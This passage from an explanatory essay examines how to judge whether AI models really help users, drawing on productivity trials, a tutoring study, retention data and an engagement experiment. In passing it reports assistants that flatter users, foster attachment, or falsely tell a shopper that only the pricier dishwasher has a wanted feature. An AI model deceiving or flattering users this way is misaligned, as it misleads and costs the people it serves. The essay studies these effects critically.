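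The programmers misjudged the direction of the effect even after finishing the work. They knew how long each task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition. A delayed rating won't help much if the user still hasn't seen what would have happened otherwise.

The slowdown may no longer apply. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers from the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

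METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the effect. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the experiment is likely to underestimate its benefit. METR thinks AI tools probably speed programmers up now. METR (2025) had already described people's poor estimates as a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

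The first trial is still a reason to time the work rather than ask "How much time did this save you?" It didn't measure satisfaction, so it doesn't show that the programmers were wrong to be satisfied. Someone may reasonably enjoy a tool that saves no time, and one programmer hesitated to join the second experiment because "I really like using AI!"

The wording of a question also matters. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But across three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median reported increase was only 1.4 to 2 times. People can use AI to finish many tasks that weren't worth doing before, which raises speed more than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, which may be because they knew to distrust their impressions or because they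 over-corrected.

Students can make a similar mistake about their own learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, with a version designed to act as a tutor, or without AI. All of them later took a test without AI. The table compares both AI groups with the students who had none, and includes the students' own impressions, taken from The Hechinger Report's account of an early draft of the paper.

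| Assistant | Practice grades | Later test grades | What students thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned no less |
| Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done significantly better |

Students with the ordinary version often just asked for the answer, and PsyPost describes them copying flawed solutions without understanding them. A satisfaction survey right after practice would probably have missed the harm. Practice grades would have missed it too, although they objectively measure success at the task.

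Ordinary chat was bad for students who wanted to learn mathematics, but the result doesn't show that it is always worse for the user. An accountant who will always have the software, for example, may care only about getting the sum right. The version with safeguards largely avoided the loss, so the result also doesn't show that all AI tutors harm learning. The chatbot in the 2023 experiment answered only about half the practice problems correctly, so a current assistant might produce different results.

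### Choosing a later measure

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but developers still need a way to measure it. Each of the main options has a different weakness.

| Measure | Main advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Doesn't depend on the user's impression | The task may not be what the user really needed |
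| Follow-up survey | Users have had time to see the result | Few people reply, and they may still not know |
| Expert review of a sample | Experts can find errors that users miss | It is expensive, and experts don't know the user's circumstances |
| Return visits | The data cover everyone and cost little | Unsolved problems and dependence also bring people back |

Task success works best as a measure when the task has a definite end, such as a booked flight or a repaired program. Counting output is riskier. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from this only that researchers' output at least doubled. Even that inference assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

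Follow-up surveys lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) answered. At that response rate, if 70% of those who replied were satisfied, the share among everyone originally surveyed could be anywhere from 26% to 89%. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing replies, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

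Later outcomes are also noisy, because many other things happen to a user in the meantime. In Cheng and colleagues' study of conversations about real conflicts, about 150 users of each version of the assistant would usually have been enough to detect the immediate difference in quality ratings. If the difference a month later is only 0.1 standard deviations, a developer would need about 1,570 replies for each version, which means surveying about 4,200 people for each at a reply rate of 37%.

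It's harder still to attribute an outcome to one answer. Someone who asks an assistant 50 questions about a job search and then finds a job can't say which answer helped, or whether any did. A developer can randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant for a month and compare the groups. This shows which version did better overall, but training usually needs a score for each answer. Simulated hindsight can provide that score without the wait if the simulation predicts outcomes well enough. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the average benefit was still positive with a weaker simulator, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the stronger one. The consequences of a job search or a quarrel would be much harder to predict.

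Expert review can attribute an error to a specific answer before anyone is harmed. For example, a toxicologist can reject the advice "just reheat the rice" before anyone follows it. But random samples often miss rare problems. If a serious problem occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no cases. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 conversations. Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more from topics such as health and relationships, where serious problems are more common.

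### Return visits and dependence

Companies often measure return visits or retention, the share of users still active after some period. These figures seem to reflect what people do rather than what they say, and people usually return to things that help them. But someone whose problem is solved in one visit has less reason to come back than someone who needs three. People can also want to repeat an experience while enjoying it less, as with gambling.

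Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with assistants. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal. Then they assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions and had them hold a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

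In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful. Yet those versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve psychological or social health.

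A developer who judged these versions by whether people wanted to return would favour the friendlier ones even as their appeal faded. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model. Kirk and colleagues' evidence doesn't show addiction, though. They scheduled the daily conversations, so they couldn't observe who would have kept returning unprompted. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine. Enjoyment and attachment also peaked at a moderate level of friendliness rather than the highest.

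Answers about what people would give up to keep an assistant are ambiguous in the same way. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This could reflect how valuable the tools are, how dependent respondents are on them, or careless answers to a hypothetical question. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month.

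Direct measures of well-being are more informative, and they sometimes show benefits from using an assistant. In a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that resilience rose among students who were given the app and stayed steady in the comparison group. The app also helped with positive feelings but made no detectable difference to negative ones. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but left open whether the effect lasts. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being a year later. That study didn't assign people to use a companion, so the link may instead reflect people using companions more as their lives got worse.

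### Who decides that a satisfied user was badly served?

All of these measures can conflict with a user's own report that they are happy, so relying on them can seem paternalistic. An adult may prefer comfort to accuracy, finished homework to learning, or a pleasant tool to a fast one. A researcher who calls such a person badly served may only be substituting different values. Developers also have their own interests, and could dismiss any complaint by claiming a "long-term benefit" that is hard to disprove. An assistant built to pursue long-term benefit might lecture its users, who already penalise moralising refusals heavily.

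One reply is to rely on the user's own later judgment. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the participants themselves, not an expert, lowered their average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 after learning what they had bought. Anyone still happy with the purchase could say so and keep it. If someone's satisfaction depends on a false belief about a product, correcting the belief and asking again respects their preferences better than relying on the first rating.

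Hindsight feedback works less well when users can't see what they missed. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback claimed that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The customer would later find that the racks were adjustable, and so would have no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The researchers also tested feedback that revealed all the options, which would expose the false claim, but nobody can list every option outside a simulated shop.

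Later ratings can also favour bad advice when most people who follow it are lucky. Suppose 5% of people who eat rice left out overnight fall ill. Among those told it was safe, the ones who stay well rate the assistant 5 out of 5 and the ones who fall ill rate it 1, for an average of 4.8. People told to throw the rice away never learn whether it would have made them ill, so they rate the assistant 4. The dangerous advice scores higher even though people rated it after learning the outcome, because a five-point scale can't show how much worse food poisoning is than wasted rice. An evaluator would have to weight outcomes by severity, or judge the advice by the risk known when the assistant gave it.

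The assistant may also change the person who gives the later rating. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to see the relationship-seeking versions as relatively more like a friend than a tool. A user who has grown attached to an assistant may sincerely approve of it whenever they are asked later. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that the same may be true of a user who has adopted a false belief from an assistant. Someone can check the belief against the facts, but no fact settles whether the user's judgment from before or after they became attached should count.

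The charge of paternalism is weaker when someone other than the user is harmed. If an assistant persuades a user not to apologise to a friend, the user's satisfaction, whether measured immediately or later, doesn't show how the friend was affected.

When a choice mainly affects the user, an evaluator can reduce the problem by asking the user's aim before the conversation. A student could choose between "help me finish" and "help me learn", and the evaluator could then judge the assistant by the finished homework in the first case and by a later test without AI in the second. A school might still insist on the test for a student who chose to finish. That would be paternalistic, but schools make such decisions openly and parents can object, whereas the people affected by a developer's choice of metric usually can't see it.
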